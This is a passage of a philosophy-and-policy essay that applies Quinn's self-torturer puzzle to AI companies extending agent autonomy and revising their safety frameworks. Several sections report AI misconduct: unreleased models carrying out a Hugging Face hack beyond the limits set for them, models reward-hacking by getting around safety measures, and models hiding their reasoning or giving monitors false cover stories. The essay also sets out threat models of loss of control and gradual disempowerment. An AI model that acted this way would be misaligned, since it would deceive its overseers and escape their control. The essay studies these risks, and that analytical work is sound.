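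Now suppose that two rival firms are polluting a lake, and each must decide whether to stop. The table shows what the outcome is worth to a firm, depending on what the other does:

| | The other firm stops | The other firm carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **This firm carries on** | 2 | 1 |

Each firm would stop if it were sure that the other would, because 3 is more than 2. If it expects the other to carry on, it carries on too. A reliable guarantee that both will stop would solve their problem. Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, illustrates the need for such a guarantee using the example of catalytic converters, which reduce pollution from car exhausts. Paying for a converter makes sense for one driver only if everyone else will pay for one too.

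If carrying on alone is worth 4 instead of 2, a guarantee about the other firm is no longer enough, because each firm does better by carrying on whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer that both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner 2006) describes as the standard model of environmental problems between countries. The usual remedy is an enforceable penalty. Here, a fine of 2 for carrying on would make stopping the better choice whatever the other firm does. With or without the fine, each firm can rank the outcomes from best to worst, so neither has cyclic preferences.

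A majority vote can also run in a circle when no voter's preferences do. Three directors of an airport are considering a new runway:

- Alice wants a long runway most, then a short one, then none.
- Bola wants a short runway most, then none, then a long one.
- Carmen wants no runway most, but thinks a short one would be useless, so she prefers a long one to a short one.

Alice and Bola vote for a short runway over none. Alice and Carmen then vote to lengthen it. The airport now has a long runway, although Bola and Carmen would both rather have none. The result depends on the order of the votes. If the directors had first chosen between a long runway and none, and then compared the winner with a short one, they would have built the short one.

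In the last case, the chooser gains and other people are harmed. A workshop owner saves $10,000 on every barrel he tips into a river, and a village downstream drinks the water. He would tip in all thousand barrels. His preferences are transitive and he has made no mistake about his own interests, but he is wronging the villagers. Gardiner argues that climate change is partly like this. The present generation gets cheap energy, later generations suffer much of the harm, and each new generation faces the same incentive once it has the power to decide. Hourdequin reports in *Comments on Gardiner* that one remedy Gardiner proposes is a global constitutional convention focused on future generations.

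One can test whether a real case is Quinn's puzzle by imagining it with no rivals and with one person who makes every decision and bears all the harm. If every step is still tempting and the whole series is still a disaster, the case has the puzzle's structure. If the workshop owner had to drink the river water himself, the injustice would be gone, but he could become a self-torturer.

### A thousand harmless torturers

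Parfit's best-known example of harm from tiny steps involves many choosers. Edmonds (2025) retells it in *Thought experiment 11*. In the first version, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, once every ten seconds. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but after just under three hours every victim is in severe pain. In the second version, each torturer presses a button once, which turns every victim's switch by one step. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

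The torturers in the second version seem just as guilty. Parfit suggests that if we cannot blame each of them for the effects of his own act, we must appeal to "what the torturers together do".

Parfit also argues that pain can change unnoticeably, so that someone minds it slightly less without noticing the difference. He imagines a thousand people who each add a pint of water to a cart for a thousand desperately thirsty men. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice once he has a tenth of a pint. If such small amounts could not relieve pain, then by the same reasoning as Chappell's about the dial, a full pint would relieve a man's thirst no better than a tenth of a pint.

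Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that the self-torturer should expect some steps on the dial to cause more pain, and they apply this argument to such cases. It can be combined with the averaging argument, in which the whole dial adds 100 units of pain and the average step adds 0.1. A torturer who moves a thousand victims up by an average step therefore causes 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units of pain, as much as one who takes a single victim through the whole dial.

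This sum assumes that one can add up the pains of different people. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Edmonds quotes, calls Parfit's solution "not uncontentious". Taking one victim from 0 to 1,000 may be worse than taking a thousand victims from 0 to 1.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, shows that some step must do harm without assuming that "worse than" is transitive. His argument uses a lottery, which one can set out as follows:

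1. Someone draws a number from 0 to 999 at random. You can set the victim's machine to that number or to the next one up.
2. If no setting is worse than the one below it, choosing the higher setting can't make the victim worse off, whatever the number is.
3. But choosing the higher setting leaves the chances of settings 1 to 999 unchanged. It only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting 0 with an equal chance of setting 1,000.
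4. That is clearly worse for the victim, so at least one setting must be worse than the one below it.

The same lottery creates a problem for the self-torturer. Whatever number is drawn, he would rather have the next setting up and another $10,000. Yet choosing the higher setting every time only replaces the chance of ending at 0 with an equal chance of ending at 1,000, and he prefers 0. A defender of his preferences has to reject one of these two ways of judging the lottery.

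The harmless torturers are not in the self-torturer's position, because other people feel the pain and none of the torturers needs to have cyclic preferences. The example is still relevant to companies, because a thousand employees could each approve one small change and truthfully say that their own change made no noticeable difference. If Parfit is right, that does not excuse them. The company may also have acted against its own preferences, if it has preferences.

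### Is a company the same chooser next year?

Quinn's self-torturer receives the money and feels the pain himself, and his tastes never change. A company keeps its name, debts and contracts for decades, but its managers leave, its investors sell their shares and its targets change. If the people who gained from the early steps have left by the time the harm occurs, the company is more like the workshop owner upstream of the village than the self-torturer.

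A company can lose track of its aims when its managers change, even if the aims themselves stay the same. Suppose it has the cyclic preferences of the earlier worked example, and likes the higher of two settings only when they are less than 100 apart. Each manager serves for 50 steps, so the first takes the company from 0 to 50, the second from 50 to 100, and so on. Every manager leaves the company at a setting it prefers to the one it had when he started. The twentieth leaves it at 1,000, although it would rather have been at 0 ever since the second manager's last step. A manager won't discover this if he compares only the beginning and end of his own term.

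Gardiner, writing about generations, argues that agents who exist at the same time could unite into one, but that agents spread over time can at best act "as if they were a single agent". A company's managers are in a better position than generations, because they often overlap and can explain their decisions to their successors. It seems reasonable to treat a company as one chooser to the extent that lasting aims guide its decisions and someone in it is responsible for the whole series of steps.

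The question largely doesn't arise for a company or society that has no lasting aims. Andreou notes that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for a chooser that changes so much that it has no large-scale, continuing concerns. Such a company could still do great harm, but it would not be failing by its own standards.

It is also unclear whether a plan can bind people who did not make it. Quinn's case for resolute choice relied on the self-torturer having foreseen his later preferences, but founders can't foresee the preferences of everyone who will run the company after them. White's rule fits a company better because it needs no actual plan. If the company is one chooser, a new manager who takes it from step 399 to step 400 must be able to justify its whole advance from 0, but if he is responsible only for his own term, he can ignore the first 399 steps.

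Andreou thinks that rationality favours keeping to earlier intentions only when this is necessary to avoid self-defeating behaviour. That condition may be easier to meet in a company, where Bratman's slippery slope is also more plausible than it is for a lone rational person. A manager who goes one step past an inherited limit can't be confident that successors he has never met will stop soon afterwards. They may treat his departure as a precedent and have no other limit that they all recognise.

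A company can also make a limit harder to break, which the self-torturer can't do. Andreou describes someone who joins a retirement scheme that takes money from her pay automatically and penalises withdrawals. A company could sign a contract with a penalty for exceeding the limit, or write the limit into its charter. Later managers would then have a reason to comply even if they didn't care about their predecessors' plan. But a limit in the charter gives little protection if the managers it restrains can change the charter by themselves.

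## Do companies that grant AI more autonomy face this choice?

Philosophers have applied Quinn's puzzle to dieting, pollution and climate policy, but nobody seems to have published work applying it to AI autonomy. Comparing an AI company to the self-torturer is therefore an analogy, and its strength depends on how many of Quinn's conditions hold for the company.

In the analogy, each setting on the dial is a level of AI autonomy, and a company turns the dial up when it lets an AI system do more without a person's approval. The table gives a verdict on whether each of six conditions holds for companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It leaves out rivalry and harm to outsiders, which are separate problems with different remedies.

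| In Quinn's story | For an AI company | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every step pays | Each extension of autonomy promises a commercial gain | Met |
| No step hurts noticeably | No extension seems to add much danger | Partly met |
| Only the self-torturer turns the dial | Only the company decides how much autonomy its systems have | Partly met |
| He would rather be at 0 than at 1,000 | The company would refuse the final arrangement if someone offered it all at once | Partly met |
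| He can never turn back | The company cannot withdraw autonomy it has granted | Partly met |
| He can try every setting in advance | The company can safely test later levels of autonomy | Not met |

### What companies gain

In September 2026 OpenAI launched agents called Dots, along with a new $500-a-month subscription, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative if the user has connected the necessary accounts. They were available only on a $100-a-month plan at first, but OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan on December 2, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

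The cheaper plan brought Dots to more customers, but it did not let any single agent do more, so it was not a step up the dial. Giving agents a new kind of access would be. In *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Parvez (2026) compares Dots with a rival assistant from Meta and notes that the two can access emails, logins and calendars, and in some cases phone notifications. Each kind of access makes an assistant more useful, which gives customers more reason to pay for it.

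Businesses also gain when people no longer have to check an agent's work as it goes. Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production*, on Anthropic's website, that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" once programming agents run for hours or many run at once. Anthropic also found that the success rate of its programming agent, Claude Code, on its own employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times people intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures do not show that autonomy caused the success. But a company that sees both changes has a good reason to keep granting more autonomy.

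The self-torturer knows he will get his $10,000, whereas OpenAI can only hope to profit. Forlini reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Dots need so much computing power that OpenAI had to make its models more efficient before it could offer them for $20.

But uncertain pay can be just as tempting. A self-torturer offered a coin toss for $20,000 every week would probably still turn the dial. OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. A company in that position may find a promising product harder to refuse than Quinn's self-torturer finds a payment, since he could live on what he has already made.

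### How big the steps are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

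Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by about 4.5% a week, which hardly anyone would notice, but about tenfold a year, an obvious change. In that respect the trend closely resembles Quinn's dial. But time horizons measure what models can do, not what companies let them do, and companies release new models every few months instead of improving them a little each week.

Anthropic's usage data come closer to measuring autonomy. The company recorded how long Claude Code worked each time before it stopped. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the duration that only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, or by about a minute and a half a week. The rise continued smoothly as new models came out, so better models cannot fully explain it. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds throughout,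 so autonomy grew almost only in the most ambitious uses.

Permissions changed in bigger pieces. Anthropic alone took several public steps in 2026:

- On June 9 it began a public test of agents that run on a schedule, which Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) describes. The agents can use a customer's access keys without seeing them in readable form.
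- From August 14, under the policy in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an automated check replaced a person's approval of each action by default on most of its subscription plans.
- On November 13 it published a guide to agents that run indefinitely and determine for themselves when to act, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026).

Anyone following the company could see these changes, but it is much harder to tell how much danger each one added, if any. In Anthropic's tests, the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did. Users had been approving 97% of requests, which suggests that many were no longer reading them carefully. The August change may therefore have made the agent both more autonomous and safer. A higher setting on Quinn's dial always means more current, so the comparison fails wherever a company adds a good enough safeguard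 along with the autonomy.

Some steps are plainly large. In April 2026 Anthropic noticed a sharp jump in hacking ability in a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it gave the model only to selected organisations.

In September, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Less than a day later it launched Dots, always-on agents that ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). These two decisions are weak evidence that companies find it easier to refuse a step when its danger is obvious.

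It is unclear what would make a step small. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. A small rise in a test score could reflect a large gain in what a model can do, and a large rise could reflect a small gain. Without such a scale, nobody can divide the total danger by the number of steps to get an average, as one can with the self-torturer's pain. But Elga's lottery argument does not need a scale, because if the highest level of autonomy is worse than the lowest, some step between them must make things worse.

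Companies may also be unsure which setting they have reached. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's figures to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At METR's rate, an error of that size equals more than four months of progress. The self-torturer, by contrast, can read his setting off the dial but cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next.

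The measurements are also weakest on judgment, which matters a lot when nobody is checking an agent's work. In one of METR's tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a separate analysis, the research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. A company may know fairly well how good its agent is at writing code but know much less about whether the agent will recognise a request it should question.

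The large jumps weaken the analogy but don't invalidate it. Tenenbaum and Raffman argued that the puzzle remains even when each step hurts slightly, as long as the payment still seems worth it. A company can be in the same position if it knows that every extension of autonomy adds some risk and finds that risk acceptable each time.

### Who turns the dial

Only the self-torturer can turn his dial, but a company shares control of AI autonomy with its customers, who can grant the AI more autonomy without any new decision by the company. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% among people who had used it 750 times.

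These users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention. Anthropic concludes that experienced people supervise by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action beforehand. The company also decides how much freedom users may give the agent, so it could lower that limit.

A permission can also become more dangerous while its wording stays the same. An assistant that is allowed to send emails can do little harm if it writes clumsily, but a good deal more if it can convincingly imitate its user's colleagues. A company that gives a stronger model the same permissions has in effect turned the self-torturer's dial, even if nobody there thinks of it as granting more autonomy.

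AI systems sometimes act outside the limits their developers set. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had granted them that much autonomy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. So if a company stops granting autonomy but keeps training stronger models, the models' autonomy may still increase.

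### Where the series leads

The self-torturer knows that setting 1,000 is agony because he has felt it, whereas people at AI companies disagree about what giving AI full autonomy would lead to.

Granting AI more autonomy could end with people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some want the companies to stop training new models altogether, while others think the problem can be fixed.

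The other possible end needs no escape or rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, spending and cooperation.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper at a job, companies and governments have reasons to give it that job, and they may fall behind if they refuse.
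3. Institutions that need people less also have less reason to serve them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies, for example, would depend less on its citizens' wages.
4. Losses in one area make losses in another more likely. Companies with AI workforces could use their wealth to influence governments, and those governments could make rules that favour such companies.
5. In the end people might be unable to regain their influence, even though nobody had intended them to lose it.

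Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes up this idea but imagines a future in which AI always acts in people's interests. People hand over one decision after another because the AI makes better ones, until they can no longer decide for themselves. Krook assumes that no reward could make up for losing control of one's own life, just as the self-torturer thinks no reward could make up for being at setting 1,000. The steps are also tempting for much the same reason in both cases. But Krook's prediction rests on assumptions about how capable AI will become and how people will respond, and critics could reject either.

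The evidence that companies expect a disaster is mixed. Mills does not say what proportion of employees have these fears, and those who discuss them with a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But some leaders have expressed similar concerns in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems act as people intend, wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

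Companies may not face this choice if researchers solve the problem of control before AI systems gain much more autonomy, because the higher settings might then be harmless, or even very good. Some people expect developers to solve it by fixing problems as they come up, as engineers did with aircraft. Autonomy already has a good record in some areas. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That record is evidence against the idea that more autonomy always means more harm, though it does not show that an AI system with access to a company's computers would be safe.

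Whether a company is in the self-torturer's position depends on which of these views it holds. A company that expects the top of the dial to be safe prefers each setting to the one before, and also prefers the top to the bottom. Its preferences are transitive, so its choices pose no puzzle, though it may be badly wrong about AI. A company that expects disaster and goes on only because its rivals would go on without it isn't a self-torturer either.

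A company faces the puzzle if it would refuse the whole series of steps but still finds its next step worth taking. Even a 10% chance of permanently losing control of AI might be enough to make it prefer the start of the series to the end. Anthropic may be such a company. Its spokesperson told Mills that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", which implies that some steps would not be worth what it would gain from them. But a self-torturer could sincerely say the same every week and still keep turning up the dial.

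### Turning back

Waymo is a clear example of a company taking back some of the autonomy it had given its cars. On November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, having already paused them once that year. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

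Waymo was therefore able to withdraw one kind of autonomy within days and keep much of its business. It could restore that autonomy later, as it had after the first pause. This was easy because one company ran all the cars, a regulator could give it an order, and it is obvious whether a car is on a freeway. It also helped that passengers could take a slower route or another company's taxi.

An AI agent can be even easier to restrain, technically. A Claude Code user can go back to approving each action by changing a setting, and the program returns to manual approval automatically if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. People's dependence on the agent is more likely to make it hard to restrain.

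Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of programming agents has more than doubled since late 2025. AI companies rely on these tools too. When Willison (2026) asked two Anthropic employees how the company runs Claude Code safely, they said that almost everyone there uses auto mode, the version with the automated check.

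These figures show that people use agents heavily, but not that they would struggle to stop. Someone who programs with an agent for 20 hours a week may still know how to work without one. A business that had stopped hiring people who could do or check the work would need longer to stop using agents. Krook expects the loss of skills to spread from technical work to critical thinking and even caring for other people. If so, a company could withdraw its agents at any time, but its customers could no longer manage without them. The usage data do not show that this has happened yet.

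Reducing an agent's autonomy also doesn't undo what it has already done. Anthropic had a Claude model classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and about 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of these were presumably trivial, and some actions in the sample may have been tests. A stolen password or a leaked document would be more serious.

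For now, companies are therefore much freer than the self-torturer, who can't turn his dial back after even the first step. They can still reduce the autonomy they have granted, but this gets harder as more people come to rely on the agents.

### Trying the later settings

Companies can and do test the next step. OpenAI spent about two months improving Dots with customers on its $100 plan before offering Dots more widely. Anthropic's employees used auto mode before it became the default for customers. Trials like these are often better than the self-torturer's, because they last longer and take place in ordinary working conditions.

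The self-torturer can try setting 1,000 in the first week, but no AI company can test the highest levels of autonomy in advance. The models that would run at those levels don't exist yet, and how dangerous they are will depend on what they can do.

Tests of the strongest existing models can also mislead. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The self-torturer would face a similar problem if his device delivered less current during trials than it would for the rest of his life.

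A trial can also do harm itself. The models behind the Hugging Face hack had not been released, so withholding them from customers did not confine the danger to the company. A two-month trial of an agent with a few thousand people also could not reveal the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would take years and involve many institutions.

Companies do not know how fast the later settings will arrive. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Progress that used to take a year would take about six months, but could take as little as four or as long as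 nine.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Customers, governments and rival companies therefore know even less than these researchers about what is coming.

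The biggest difference between the self-torturer and an AI company is how much each knows. Quinn gave the self-torturer full information so that nobody could blame ignorance for his ruin. If a company grants AI too much autonomy, ignorance could be a large part of the explanation.

### Gradual harm or a hidden limit?

Quinn's own version of the puzzle, in which harm builds up gradually, fits the dependence on AI that worries Krook, as well as Kulveit and colleagues. People would lose skills and influence slowly, and going slightly too far would do only slightly more harm than stopping in time. But this version fits society better than a single company, because the self-torturer feels all of his pain, whereas the loss would fall on millions of people and the company's own accounts might show only growth.

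A series of risks with an unknown limit is the better model for a company deciding whether to give its agents more autonomy. Its employees fear a disaster in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People may not notice that ability fading. While it lasts, each step can look better than the one before, with more tasks done and fewer interruptions, as Anthropic saw among its own staff. In Elson's model of the dial, by contrast, the steps become visibly worse as the self-torturer nears the top.

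The model does not fit perfectly. Nobody knows whether there is a sharp limit. If there is one, incidents such as the Hugging Face hack may be warnings of it, like the first cracks under Liski and Salanié's skater. The risk also varies from step to step, whereas the smoker's cigarettes are all equally dangerous. It probably rises as agents become more capable and gain access to more important systems, and falls when a company improves its safeguards. The smoker example better fits everyday accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. These become more frequent as people use agents more, even if no agent gains autonomy, but a company can count them and insure against them.

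On this reading, the company's problem differs from the self-torturer's. The self-torturer knows every relevant fact and still cannot say where to stop, because his preferences do not determine a best stopping point. A company might have a best stopping point, as standard choice theory requires, but be unable to find it because it doesn't know the odds. More evidence would not help the self-torturer, but it could help the company a great deal if it arrives before the company reaches the limit.

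Dependence on AI agents would make a hidden limit more dangerous. A company that has gone slightly past the limit can sometimes recover by turning back quickly, and Waymo needed only days to take its cars off freeways. If a business needed a year to learn to work without its agents, it might notice the warning early and still be unable to turn back soon enough.

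## What would the solutions ask of AI companies, and have they done it?

A company that doesn't know where its limit lies can still choose a stopping point in advance, as Quinn advised the self-torturer to do. Several AI companies have tried something similar by publishing frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states which AI capabilities call for which safeguards, or for stopping. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

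These frameworks fit Quinn's advice only loosely. Most of their thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, rather than how much the company lets it do. The threshold closest to AI autonomy is the one for models that could take over AI research from a company's staff.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required the company to have the next level ready when a model reached a dangerous capability. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those safeguards aren't ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

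The company did act as its models neared the first important threshold. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, though it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and they included programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Because the safeguards were ready, the company did not have to pause.

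It had left the later levels largely undefined, but had committed to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below. This was like the self-torturer planning to stop at setting 300 and decide there what to do about setting 400. It dropped the commitment in March 2025.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that confirming this was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy that dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

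The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay development only in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
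- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for. In other cases, the policy commits the company to "strongly consider" pausing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but gave it credit for admitting this instead of quietly breaking them later.

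### Did new facts justify the changes?

Under Quinn's rule, a reasonable plan still binds if it correctly anticipated the facts. A company may therefore change a threshold because it has learned something, but not merely because its models are getting close to that threshold. Readers can apply this test using the policy's change log.

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason | Did it rest on new facts? |
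|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | If a model can copy itself and survive on its own, this leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not require them | Possibly, since the company had studied the threats further |
| October 2024 | No exact safety margin before a threshold (it had been a sixfold increase in scale) | Tests could not measure the margin reliably | Yes, but they could also support a wider margin |
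| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups | Partly |
| May 2025 | Third-level security need not stop sophisticated insiders | The main threats at that level do not depend on employees stealing a model | It gave an argument, not new evidence |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Unclear test results, slow governments, and safeguards that one company cannot provide alone | Partly |

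The company had also missed some requirements before it relaxed them. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But when a company breaks a rule and then relaxes it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it learned the rule was mistaken or just found it inconvenient.

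The February 2026 rewrite is the most important case, and not all the reasons for it pass Quinn's test. Anthropic had expected from the start that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, so the difficulty of acting alone was not new information. The governments' slowness was new, since Anthropic had hoped they would be helping by then.

The company also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they ended. These problems were a good reason to revise the tests but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because someone who cannot tell whether he has reached a dangerous limit usually has more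 reason to stop. Anthropic itself had reasoned this way in 2025.

The policy's main argument for the change was that careless developers would set the pace if responsible ones stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction about its rivals, whereas Quinn's exception is for facts that the original plan failed to anticipate. This objection holds even if, as a defender can argue, it is better to change a plan before reaching the stopping point than after.

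The new policy does contain a rule much like Quinn's. Anthropic now publishes a list of goals for its safeguards and says it will try not to make them less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one of these goals, an automated method of finding ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards, about three months early. These goals help a company continue more safely, but they don't specify when it should stop.

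### What happened at the threshold

Under the current policy, the threshold for automating AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be responsible for doubling the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if efficiency and computing power together normally grew ninefold a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

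Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. In July, it clarified that a steady pace of progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI.

Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's investor prospectus, which bases this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that the two conclusions can both be true.

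The policy did not require a pause at this point unless one of the two situations involving competitors applied, but Anthropic did slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first phase of training for its next model from November to January, delayed full internal use of another model, and paused general releases of new frontier models. The delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January.

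Tenenbaum and Raffman's account of vague projects explains this behaviour better than Quinn's does. Anthropic chose to stop for a while, although nothing in its policy required it to. The weakness of this freedom is that a company that may stop at any step can, like their self-torturer, always put off stopping until the next one.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI originally said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it replaced this limit with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The change was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI (2023) had already applied the old limit to the risk that remained after safeguards.

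The new framework also dropped persuasion from the capabilities it covers. The original had a "critical" threshold for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion because it judged that the dangers did not fit its definition of severe harm, not because it had found models to be less persuasive than it had thought. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing.

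OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company set four conditions for doing so. It would:

- confirm that the risks in the world had actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
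- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI wrote this exception in advance, so using it would not break the plan, and the condition about changed risks resembles Quinn's own. The condition about overall risk is less reassuring, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, each further company can say that one more makes no meaningful difference, just as each of Parfit's thousand torturers could say about pressing a button.

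### A slower dial with no last setting

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. One reason he gave, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Quinn's rule allows a person to act on new facts of this kind, and this one supported more caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control.

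Anthropic adopted a small version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the shorter period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down is not enough.

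Häggström supposes that it would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The longer wait would give researchers more time to notice delayed harm, but neither determines where a company should stop. Quinn's self-torturer also has to wait, since he may advance only one setting a week, but he still ends up at 1,000.

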